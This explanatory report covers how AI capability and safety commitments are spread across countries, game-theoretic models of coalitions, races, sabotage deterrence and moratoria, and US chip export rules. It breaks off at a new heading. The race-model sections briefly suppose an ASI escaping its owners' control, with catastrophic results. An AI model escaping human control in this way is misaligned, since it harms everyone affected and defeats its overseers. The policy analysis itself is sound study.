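# How AI capabilities and safety commitments cluster across countries and blocs

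## What an AI bloc is and where AI capability lies

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that learn from data and use what they have learned to produce predictions, text, images, decisions or actions. An AI bloc is a group of states that act together on AI over time, whether a treaty, a declaration or a shared supply chain ties them together. In July 2026 the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but this does not make them a bloc. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a policy forum whose participants noted that the Dialogue currently has a mandate to meet only once more.

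Building advanced AI now takes so much data, capital, energy, computing power and talent that countries or other large players may need to form coalitions to pool them, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

Blocs differ in what their members share. Members of a supply group coordinate over chips, minerals and energy, as in Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains. Members of a rules group accept common legal duties, as European Union (EU) states do under the EU's AI Act. Testing groups bring together government bodies that measure what advanced models can do, and the main example is the international network of AI safety institutes. Some organisations are hard to classify, such as China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation.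 Memberships also overlap. The EU, for example, joined Pax Silica in June 2026. A state is hedging when it keeps ties with two rival groups to avoid depending on either.

Cohesion is how far a bloc's members keep to a common position when their interests diverge, and a signature is weak evidence of it. The London policy institute Chatham House sees the old transatlantic alliance, once rooted in democratic principles, turning into a "coalition of capabilities" in which governments trade economic benefits. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy whom Chatham House cites, thinks such an alliance may eventually prove stronger than one based on shared values. Chatham House expects an uncomfortable transition and considers the outcome uncertain. Pax Silica is less than a year old, so there is little evidence yet for either view. Better evidence would come from how members act when the common position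 hurts them, for example by losing them an export order or starting a quarrel with a large trading partner.

Many of the states that have to choose between groups are middle powers, but scholars disagree about which states qualify. International-relations writers variously look at military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how a country describes itself. Writers on AI have often used the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) object in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a test of economic advancement leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study's sample. They ask instead whether a jurisdiction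 hosts a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models among the most capable of their time. France and Canada come close to hosting one, since Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, but both companies fall short on estimated training compute. Below, "middle power" means any advanced or influential economy other than the United States and China, which covers both usages.

We can compare groups as different as these by asking the same four questions of each: who belongs, what the members can build, what they have promised, and what divides them. Even the question of who belongs is not trivial. The United Nations panel cites a finding by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. That number is equal to more than half of the UN's membership.

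### Who holds the computing power and the models

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is the most unevenly distributed of the common measures of AI capability. According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 was in the United States and 15% was in China. All other countries, including the whole of Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states, together had the remaining 10%. The count covers only known clusters, so a country whose government or companies keep their machines secret will look weaker than it is. It also assigns computing power by location, so a data centre that an American company runs abroad adds to the host country's share even if the host has little say over its use.

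Counts of models show a smaller American lead. The panel lists 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Caixin Global (2026), in a digest of Stanford University's AI Index, gives 50 for the United States and 30 for China. The totals differ, presumably because "notable" is a matter of judgement, but the ratio is about five to three in both, so it is more reliable than either total. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models in the panel's count. A country's AI capability therefore lies mostly in firms that its government does not own, and whose decisions about training data, safeguards and release it may not control.

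Counting models gives a middling one the same weight as a record-setting one. To compare quality, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of that index has come from the United States. In data to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Caixin Global reported in April 2026 that Stanford's index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. The two findings can both be true, because a difference of a few per cent between leading models may still take months of work to close.

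Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. It also finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months, not four. This mismatch is probably due in part to new models raising the top score in jumps, and is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

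The open-weight lag of four months and the Chinese lag of seven cover different periods and different sets of models, so comparing them is not enough alone to show that China is catching up. The sets do overlap, because some Chinese models are open-weight. One is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. One day later it ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind two American models, according to the commentator scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat the American company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so the independent ranking deserves more weight, although it covers only a single day in a fast-moving field.

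For a country without a frontier developer, the open-weight lag is arguably the most important of these numbers. It measures how long after a capability first appears the country can have it without anyone's continuing permission. The developer of an open-weight model cannot revoke access, and sensitive data can stay in the country. However, the United Nations panel warns that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that its producer can neither monitor misuse nor intervene. A downloaded model also does not give a country the means to train the next one.

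Chips produce a different ranking again. The panel lists three steps in the supply chain at which a single company holds 80% or more of the world market:

- ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures leading-edge chips.
- Nvidia, in the United States, designs AI chips.

In a table of supercomputers, the Netherlands and Taiwan are part of the 10% held by everyone else, but each hosts a company that the owners of those supercomputers cannot easily replace. Compute determines who can train a large model this year, but those who control a key part of the chip supply chain could prevent others from training one. A coalition with little compute can therefore still have considerable leverage if it includes the right two or three suppliers.

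Talent is the hardest of the four to measure because researchers move, and the country that educated them and the country that employs them may both count them. Publication counts are a common substitute, and China leads on that measure, according to Stanford figures reported in Caixin Global. But turning research into frontier models also requires compute, and China is a distant second in supercomputers. The shortage of talent inside governments may matter more for safety. The United Nations panel finds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change in AI and adapt their rules to it.

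### What makes a commitment strong

A safety commitment is a promise by a state or a company to test, limit, report on or control dangerous AI. These commitments can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest. The weakest is a declaration, a political text that creates no legal duty. A voluntary framework adds a procedure. For example, Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, provides for American developers to voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Codes of practice and official guidance rank higher, at least where they explain how a company can meet duties that a law already imposes. Statutes and ratified treaties rank highest.

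A commitment is stronger when it is legally binding, precise enough for a breach to be identified, verifiable by someone other than the party that made it, and backed by a penalty. A commitment can meet some of these criteria and not others. For example, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before the US Congress, is precise and would impose severe penalties, but it has no legal force unless Congress passes it. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and people who recklessly breach some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

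Laws already in force more often have the opposite weakness. Schwab and colleagues read the primary legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, the EU among them, and recorded every provision in four areas:

- assessment of systemic risk
- evaluation and verification
- prohibitions, with the means to detect breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, the broad class of models that includes frontier systems. Careful definitions appear mainly in guidance and strategy papers, where they have the least effect. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

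These results affect how to interpret regulatory alignment, the degree to which different countries' AI rules require the same things. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions they studied have converged in the form of their rules but diverged in how binding those rules are. For example, two countries may both have a text on incident reporting, one a statute and the other a strategy paper, and would appear aligned if only the headings were compared. The study is a working paper with data to 30 July 2026, and its count of provisions treats important and minor duties alike. Even so, sixteen jurisdictions have broad coverage while 22% of provisions have binding force, and that gap is too wide to be an artifact of how the provisions were coded.

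Verification is the scarcest element, and the shortage is worst where capability is greatest. According to the United Nations panel, companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the middle powers lacks the power to act on its findings. In the two leading countries, the obstacles to verification are political. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home. If that is right, the two countries that together host 90% of the computing power in the panel's count are also the least likely to let outsiders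 verify their commitments.

### The American term "super intelligence"

In US official texts, "super intelligence" can now mean AI in general. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, because he said "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A week later he signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

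The order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for whatever the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence covers, which is broad enough to include ordinary software for prediction and recommendation. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses a much narrower definition. The Standard reports that it reserves "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or that could wipe out humanity or strip it of power. A White House paper on "super intelligence" and a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence" may therefore have almost no subject in common, although both come from Washington in the same month.

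The order has little legal effect so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that it changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and has no penalty. But it requires the president's science adviser to propose a new federal definition within 60 days, by late November 2026. Only Congress can enact a new definition, and a broader or narrower one could change which products fall under the American laws that now refer to artificial intelligence.

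## Models that predict how states will group over AI

A state may sign an AI agreement and later find that it would do better outside it. Economists who study environmental treaties have a simple test for this problem. The test also applies to AI because when a few governments pay to keep dangerous models under control, states that pay nothing are safer too.

### Coalition stability

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving it and no outsider would gain by joining. This test comes from work on pollution treaties by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993 and Scott Barrett in 1994.

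The textbook case has N identical states, each of which decides how much effort to make, for example on safety testing. Every unit of effort brings a benefit b to every state, but only the state that makes the effort bears the cost, which is half the square of the amount. A state acting alone considers only its own benefit and makes an effort of b. The members of a coalition of k states count the benefits to one another as well, so each makes an effort of kb. In units of b², the payoffs are:

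- N − k + k²/2 for a member
- N − k + k² − 1/2 for an outsider

For any given coalition of two or more states, outsiders do better than members because they benefit from the same total effort but contribute less. But when a member leaves, the coalition shrinks and the remaining members reduce their effort. With ten states, these two effects combine as follows.

| Size of coalition | Payoff to a member | Payoff if that member leaves | Gain from leaving |
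|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

A fourth member gets 14 by staying and 15.5 by leaving, so no coalition larger than three is stable. The gain from leaving a coalition of k states is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. This doesn't depend on the total number of states, N, so the limit would still be three if the model included all 193 members of the United Nations. A coalition of three raises the combined payoff of the ten states from 95 to 143. Full cooperation would raise it to 500, so the coalition achieves only about 12% of the possible gain.

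The result changes if members receive something that outsiders do not, such as access to chips. A benefit worth 1.5 to each member is enough to keep a group of four together. Keeping all ten together requires a benefit worth 31.5, more than three times what a state earns when nobody cooperates. The example assumes that the benefit stays the same however many states join. But advanced chips are scarce, so each new member may leave fewer for the others, and existing members may prefer to keep the group small.

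The model leaves out power, threats and inequality between states. In practice, a large country can punish a state for leaving by cutting off supplies or raising tariffs. Such a threat affects a state's decision to stay in the same way as a benefit reserved for members, because both widen the gap between being inside the coalition and being outside it. The model's assumption that states are identical fits AI worst. If the Netherlands left a chip coalition, the remaining members could lose access to ASML's lithography machines, while the departure of a country with no chip industry might change very little.

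If the model is right, groups that offer no exclusive benefit should either stay very small or ask little of their members. A large group whose members kept making substantial contributions to a shared benefit, with nothing exclusive in return, would be evidence against it. The EU's AI Act binds 27 states, but they also share a single market that they would not want to lose, so it is not a clear counterexample. A better test is what members do when the benefit stops being exclusive, for instance because another supplier offers them comparable chips.

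### A race between superpowers

Race models begin with two states that are far stronger than the rest and afraid of each other. In AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens extend this idea to middle powers. They assume that no international agreement prevents the development of dangerous AI, and they concentrate on the case in which progress is fast and AI systems take over most AI research.

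Under those conditions a country's strength would depend mainly on how good its best AI is at improving AI. The leader's systems would produce the fastest improvements, and the leader could turn them into overwhelming military power. Each superpower would therefore try to be first to artificial superintelligence (ASI), used here in its older sense of AI far beyond human ability. The race would have one of three outcomes:

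- One superpower achieves a dominance that nobody can challenge.
- A superpower that sees it is losing attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, and starts a major war.
- Humans lose control of the systems, with consequences as severe as extinction.

Middle powers have few ways to influence this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding supplies, but Amadori and his co-authors expect the superpowers to build domestic supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat against an AI programme would be hard to believe because its trigger would be unclear and it could not be carried out gradually.

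The remaining strategy, called the "Vassal's Wager" in the paper, is for a middle power to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For this to succeed, the superpower has to develop ASI first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rivals and then respect its ally's sovereignty. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before it, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of all four would be about 24%. If many governments chose this strategy, states would sort into two camps, and hedging between them would become difficult.

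The weakest assumption is that a lead in AI produces decisive military power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a large body of opinion that rejects it, the "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will automate much human work without giving any state the means to prevail over all others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against ASI, and other analysts who think espionage would soon erase any lead. Rendall et al. reply that fear of a first strike can do damage even if it is unjustified, because a state that expects one may be quick to attack in a crisis.

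Some evidence that trailing states might attack comes from role-playing exercises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Its facilitators often saw strong safety work undone near the end of a game, when states that had fallen behind started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its dominance. This shows that people find the reasoning persuasive when they play a leader who has accepted its premises. It is much weaker evidence of how real leaders would act, because an actual conflict would put their cities at risk.

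An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects more broadly that AI competition has no finish line. AI Scenarios' model does need something close to a finish line, which is a lead that rivals can no longer overcome. The paper states that it cannot offer detailed forecasts if progress stalls before AI can automate research.

The United Arab Emirates is an early test of the Vassal's Wager. Chatham House describes the country as dependent on American technology but "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its capital, energy and location to win access to advanced models and a place in the American data-centre network. Forethought, a research organisation, likewise thinks middle powers have leverage because the United States needs them against China. Neither point refutes the model, because its warning is about what happens once the patron has overwhelming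 power and no longer needs the partner.

Several developments would support the model: a gap between American and Chinese systems that widens as AI does more of the research, superpowers that replace foreign chip suppliers, and middle powers that give up one patron for the other. A trailing country that stays a few months behind would be evidence against it, as would a superpower that declines to race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

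### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of attack would be a source of stability. The name is based on mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before completion rather than let the rival turn its lead into an insurmountable advantage.

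Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as a chain of three claims. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives his own estimate of how likely each claim is, assuming that the ones before it are true:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (70%).
- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
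- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it stops the United States from developing ASI alone. The result is sensitive to small changes in opinion. Someone who gave each claim 80% would get 51%, and someone who gave each 50% would get less than 13%.

The attacks could escalate from hacking to covert damage to power and data lines, the assassination of researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear detonations. Delaney thinks the milder forms are much more likely. He also thinks China might not attack at all, because it might fear retaliation or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models.

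The most damaging objection is that AI progress has no clear moment that would trigger an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that in the nuclear case each side knows exactly what it is responding to. A country developing AI, however, can add computing power and train larger models a little at a time, without ever giving its rival a clear reason to strike. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the proposal with established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line, and concludes that the current version does not meet them.

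Delaney records two replies. The first is that ambiguity can deter. No treaty specifies which Russian incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down an aircraft, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if it expected no response. The second is that limited attacks can show a rival where the line is before either side uses missiles. These replies make the threat more credible, but they also mean that states may have to cross the line to find out where it is, which is a serious weakness in a scheme meant to create stability.

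Other writers want stability without sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI system more resilient. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and with the expectation that the first state to have it will gain a lasting advantage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could increase strategic stability.

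Deterrence by sabotage would change the purpose of alliances. The United States and China would each need reliable knowledge of the other's projects, so both would have a strong interest in verification. An ally that hosted a superpower's data centres would be hosting possible targets. Delaney notes that supporters of the strategy also have a reason to oppose the strongest cybersecurity, because rivals that cannot observe or hack a project have only more violent options left. An ally may still want that security to protect its own data.

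Evidence of sabotage against large training runs, or explicit threats against them, would support the prediction. It would count against the prediction if a government became convinced that a rival was close to ASI and neither attacked nor negotiated. If the leading state moved its training into hardened underground sites, that would show that it took the threat of attack seriously but kept training anyway.

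### The Manhattan trap

A coalition of democracies could try to win an AI race instead of deterring one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites influential supporters of this idea, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". It also cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

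Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing to build ASI, but argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. The assumptions are that ASI gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival.

If ASI could disable a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They might not attack if they did not understand what ASI was, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. The racing state could try to keep the project secret, though this is unlikely to work at the necessary scale. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, and then the coalition could not count on winning.

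The coalition would also have to keep control of what it built. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. A decisive advantage requires progress too rapid for rivals to keep up, and control is hardest when progress is rapid. Even a controlled ASI would give the few people in charge of it unprecedented domestic power, which could end the liberal democracy that a democratic coalition set out to defend.

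Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state most prefers to race alone and next prefers that both sides hold back, so it races whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, those two preferences are reversed, so each state races only if it expects the other to. States can then avoid a race if they can check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy.

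The argument is most vulnerable on verification, because without it a trust dilemma can end in the same race as a prisoner's dilemma. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power and that no discrete threshold marks the arrival of ASI. Private companies build most notable models, so inspectors would probably have to distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial training. China's reluctance to open its models to third parties makes verification harder.

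Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to a race to ASI, not to the pursuit of a general technological lead, which they consider compatible with restraint. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) urge democracies to use a brief opportunity to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Such a coalition would fall into the trap if it sought ASI, or if its rivals came to believe that it did.

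Evidence for the trap would include rivals treating a democratic coalition's largest data centres as military threats, and governments accepting credible offers of mutual inspection. The case for a trust dilemma would be much weaker if a state that fully understood the dangers rejected reliable verification because it still preferred to race alone.

### When a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a state's preference changes from racing to holding back. It is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

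In one game-theoretic model, two states each choose once between racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the ASI, with ruinous results for both sides, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. Pausing is therefore milder than a permanent ban, since one state still ends up with ASI, but later and safely.

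A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. C is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win. If the rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when:

C ≥ W × p × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

Here p is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, which is 0.85 in the paper. B, the speed advantage from racing, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build ASI.

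If two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%, a gain of 0.318. It also takes on a 12.26% risk of disaster, which is 15% of 82%. In a disaster it loses the prize and suffers a further harm, C. The gain equals the expected loss when 0.318 = 0.1226 × (1 + C), so C is about 1.59. A joint pause is stable if both governments consider losing control at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good.

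The payoffs on either side of that threshold show the change from one dilemma to the other.

| What the two states do | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| This state races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| This state pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

At C = 1, racing is better whatever the rival does. At C = 3, each state prefers a joint pause but still races if it expects the other to race. Pausing is better whatever the rival does only when C reaches about 8.86. Over a wide range of intermediate values, a joint moratorium is in a state's interests, contrary to what critics claim, though they are right that it should not stop alone.

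A smaller prize makes cooperation easier. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold drops from 1.59 to 0.81. More uncertainty about ASI also helps, and doubling σ lowers the threshold to 0.76. But if racing carries a 5% risk of disaster instead of 15%, the threshold rises to 2.93, so a government that trusts its engineers will be harder to persuade to cooperate.

Unequal capabilities make a joint pause harder to reach. With a capability gap of 0.1, the leader will join a pause if C is at least 0.39, but the state behind will join only if C is at least 2.79, because it is likely to lose a safe contest anyway. With a larger gap, the leader may pause even though its rival keeps racing, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". On these formulas, measures that hold a rival back also make it less willing to pause.

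The two-player design is the main limitation for predicting how states will group. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational. They justify using two players by citing the concentration of computing power and talent, and the United Nations panel's figures confirm that computing power is concentrated. The game is also played only once, assumes both governments have the same view of C, and ignores domestic politics. States outside the game could still affect the result. A credible promise to share the benefits of ASI would lower W, and a supplier that withheld equipment could change the capability gap.

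Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the cost as higher. They point to polls, open letters, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed, and President Joe Biden's order on safety testing the same year. Much of this shows concern without showing a willingness to give anything up, and Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. His slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests a high W and perhaps a low C. It would be stronger evidence if a superpower delayed a valuable system on condition that its rival did the same. If both governments publicly rated the danger very high, could verify a pause and still refused one, the model would be missing something important.

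## American export rules that sort countries by access to chips and models

A government whose companies make something scarce can sort other countries into groups by deciding who may buy it. The countries in a group sign no agreement and may never consult one another. They share only the way the supplying government treats them, so they are not yet a bloc. But access to chips is the kind of exclusive benefit that can hold a coalition together, and the supplying government can ask for something in return.

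The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is the main agency that writes and enforces American export controls, the legal limits on selling or transferring technology abroad. Its controls also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while Group A:5 is generally for close allies and partners.

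BIS rates a chip's computing speed by its total processing performance (TPP). Its main category of advanced AI chips starts at 4,800 TPP, or lower for some densely built chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that about 750 Nvidia H100 chips total 12 million TPP, which works out to roughly 16,000 per chip.

### The diffusion framework of January 2025

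The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees across three tiers of countries. Countries in the middle tier would have faced a cap, and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts their number at about 120. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies in the middle tier, includes India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in that tier.

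| Tier | Who was in it | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, besides the United States itself | Generally no licence, if the buyer certified that it met certain conditions |
| Middle | About 120 countries | Small orders after notice to BIS; larger ones under licence, up to a national cap; more for approved companies |
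| Bottom | Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | The existing strict rules, unchanged |

BIS set two tests for the top tier. A government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country's companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only ten of the EU's 27 members made the list, although goods normally move freely within the EU's single market. To buy chips without a licence, a German company would have had to certify that it would not pass them to any company located or headquartered outside the top tier unless BIS agreed. It would therefore have needed American permission to send them to a Polish firm. The German subsidiary of a Polish company could not have used the exemption at all.

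The default allocation for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 49,000 H100s. Digital Policy Alert rounds this to 50,000 chips and notes that a government could double it through an agreement with the United States. A company could also exceed the national cap by accepting security measures that BIS could verify and becoming a "validated end user". Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that validation would give a company access to more than six times its whole country's allocation, but the company would have to reassess its business with arms-embargoed states. The middle tier therefore gave both governments and companies a reason to move closer to the United States and away from China.

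The framework also introduced a control on model weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. BIS reasoned that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so it required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open-weight models and placed no new restriction on using any model through an app or a programming interface. The tiers therefore sorted countries only by what they could build. Someone in Warsaw could still have used the best American model, but a Polish company would have struggled to get enough chips to train a rival.

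Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) places the decision amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS did not formally rescind the framework until November 2026, when it stated that it had never enforced it. The tiers therefore provide no evidence of how countries behave under a cap. The episode does show that partners who disliked their place in the ranking protested before Washington decided against enforcement.

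### Separate terms for the Emirates and for China

After the withdrawal, older rules still required a licence for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Within those rules, the Trump administration made separate arrangements with individual governments, the most generous of them with the UAE. Under a cooperation framework signed by the two countries in May 2025, BIS approved chips and servers for the Emirati government and certain companies, and the UAE agreed to match them with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

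In July 2026 BIS went further and moved the UAE out of two restricted groups and into Group A:5. It announced the change on 10 July and published the rule on 14 July. The new status sounds broader than it is. As Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains, advanced chips still need a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list. The list includes:

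- Emirati government agencies, among them the defence ministry, but not state-owned corporations
- the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, for 270 days
- eight American technology companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

Other Emirati companies must apply through a procedure that National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls undefined, so most of the companies with immediate access are American. The UAE gains data centres on its soil, but foreign companies will own much of the computing power in them.

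The official reasons for the UAE's upgrade had little to do with AI. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, along with its trade and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. The UAE's technology commitments are security commitments to prevent diversion and misuse, and it could keep all of them without testing any models for dangerous abilities.

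China also received new terms in 2026, although it stayed in the most restricted group. On 15 January, BIS began reviewing applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* (2026). The TPP limit is more than four times the threshold for BIS's category of advanced chips.

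The official text in the Federal Register (2026) also caps a seller's total shipments of the product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory must check the chips before export. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory may test a representative sample and that no company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country may control the laboratory.

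A seller that shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers could, with BIS's approval, send up to 100,000 to China. That is about twice what the diffusion framework would have allowed Poland by default over three years. The contrast shows that a country's formal group may reveal little about how many chips it can buy. It does not prove that anyone preferred China to Poland, because the two policies come from different administrations.

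### Chinese companies in other countries' data centres

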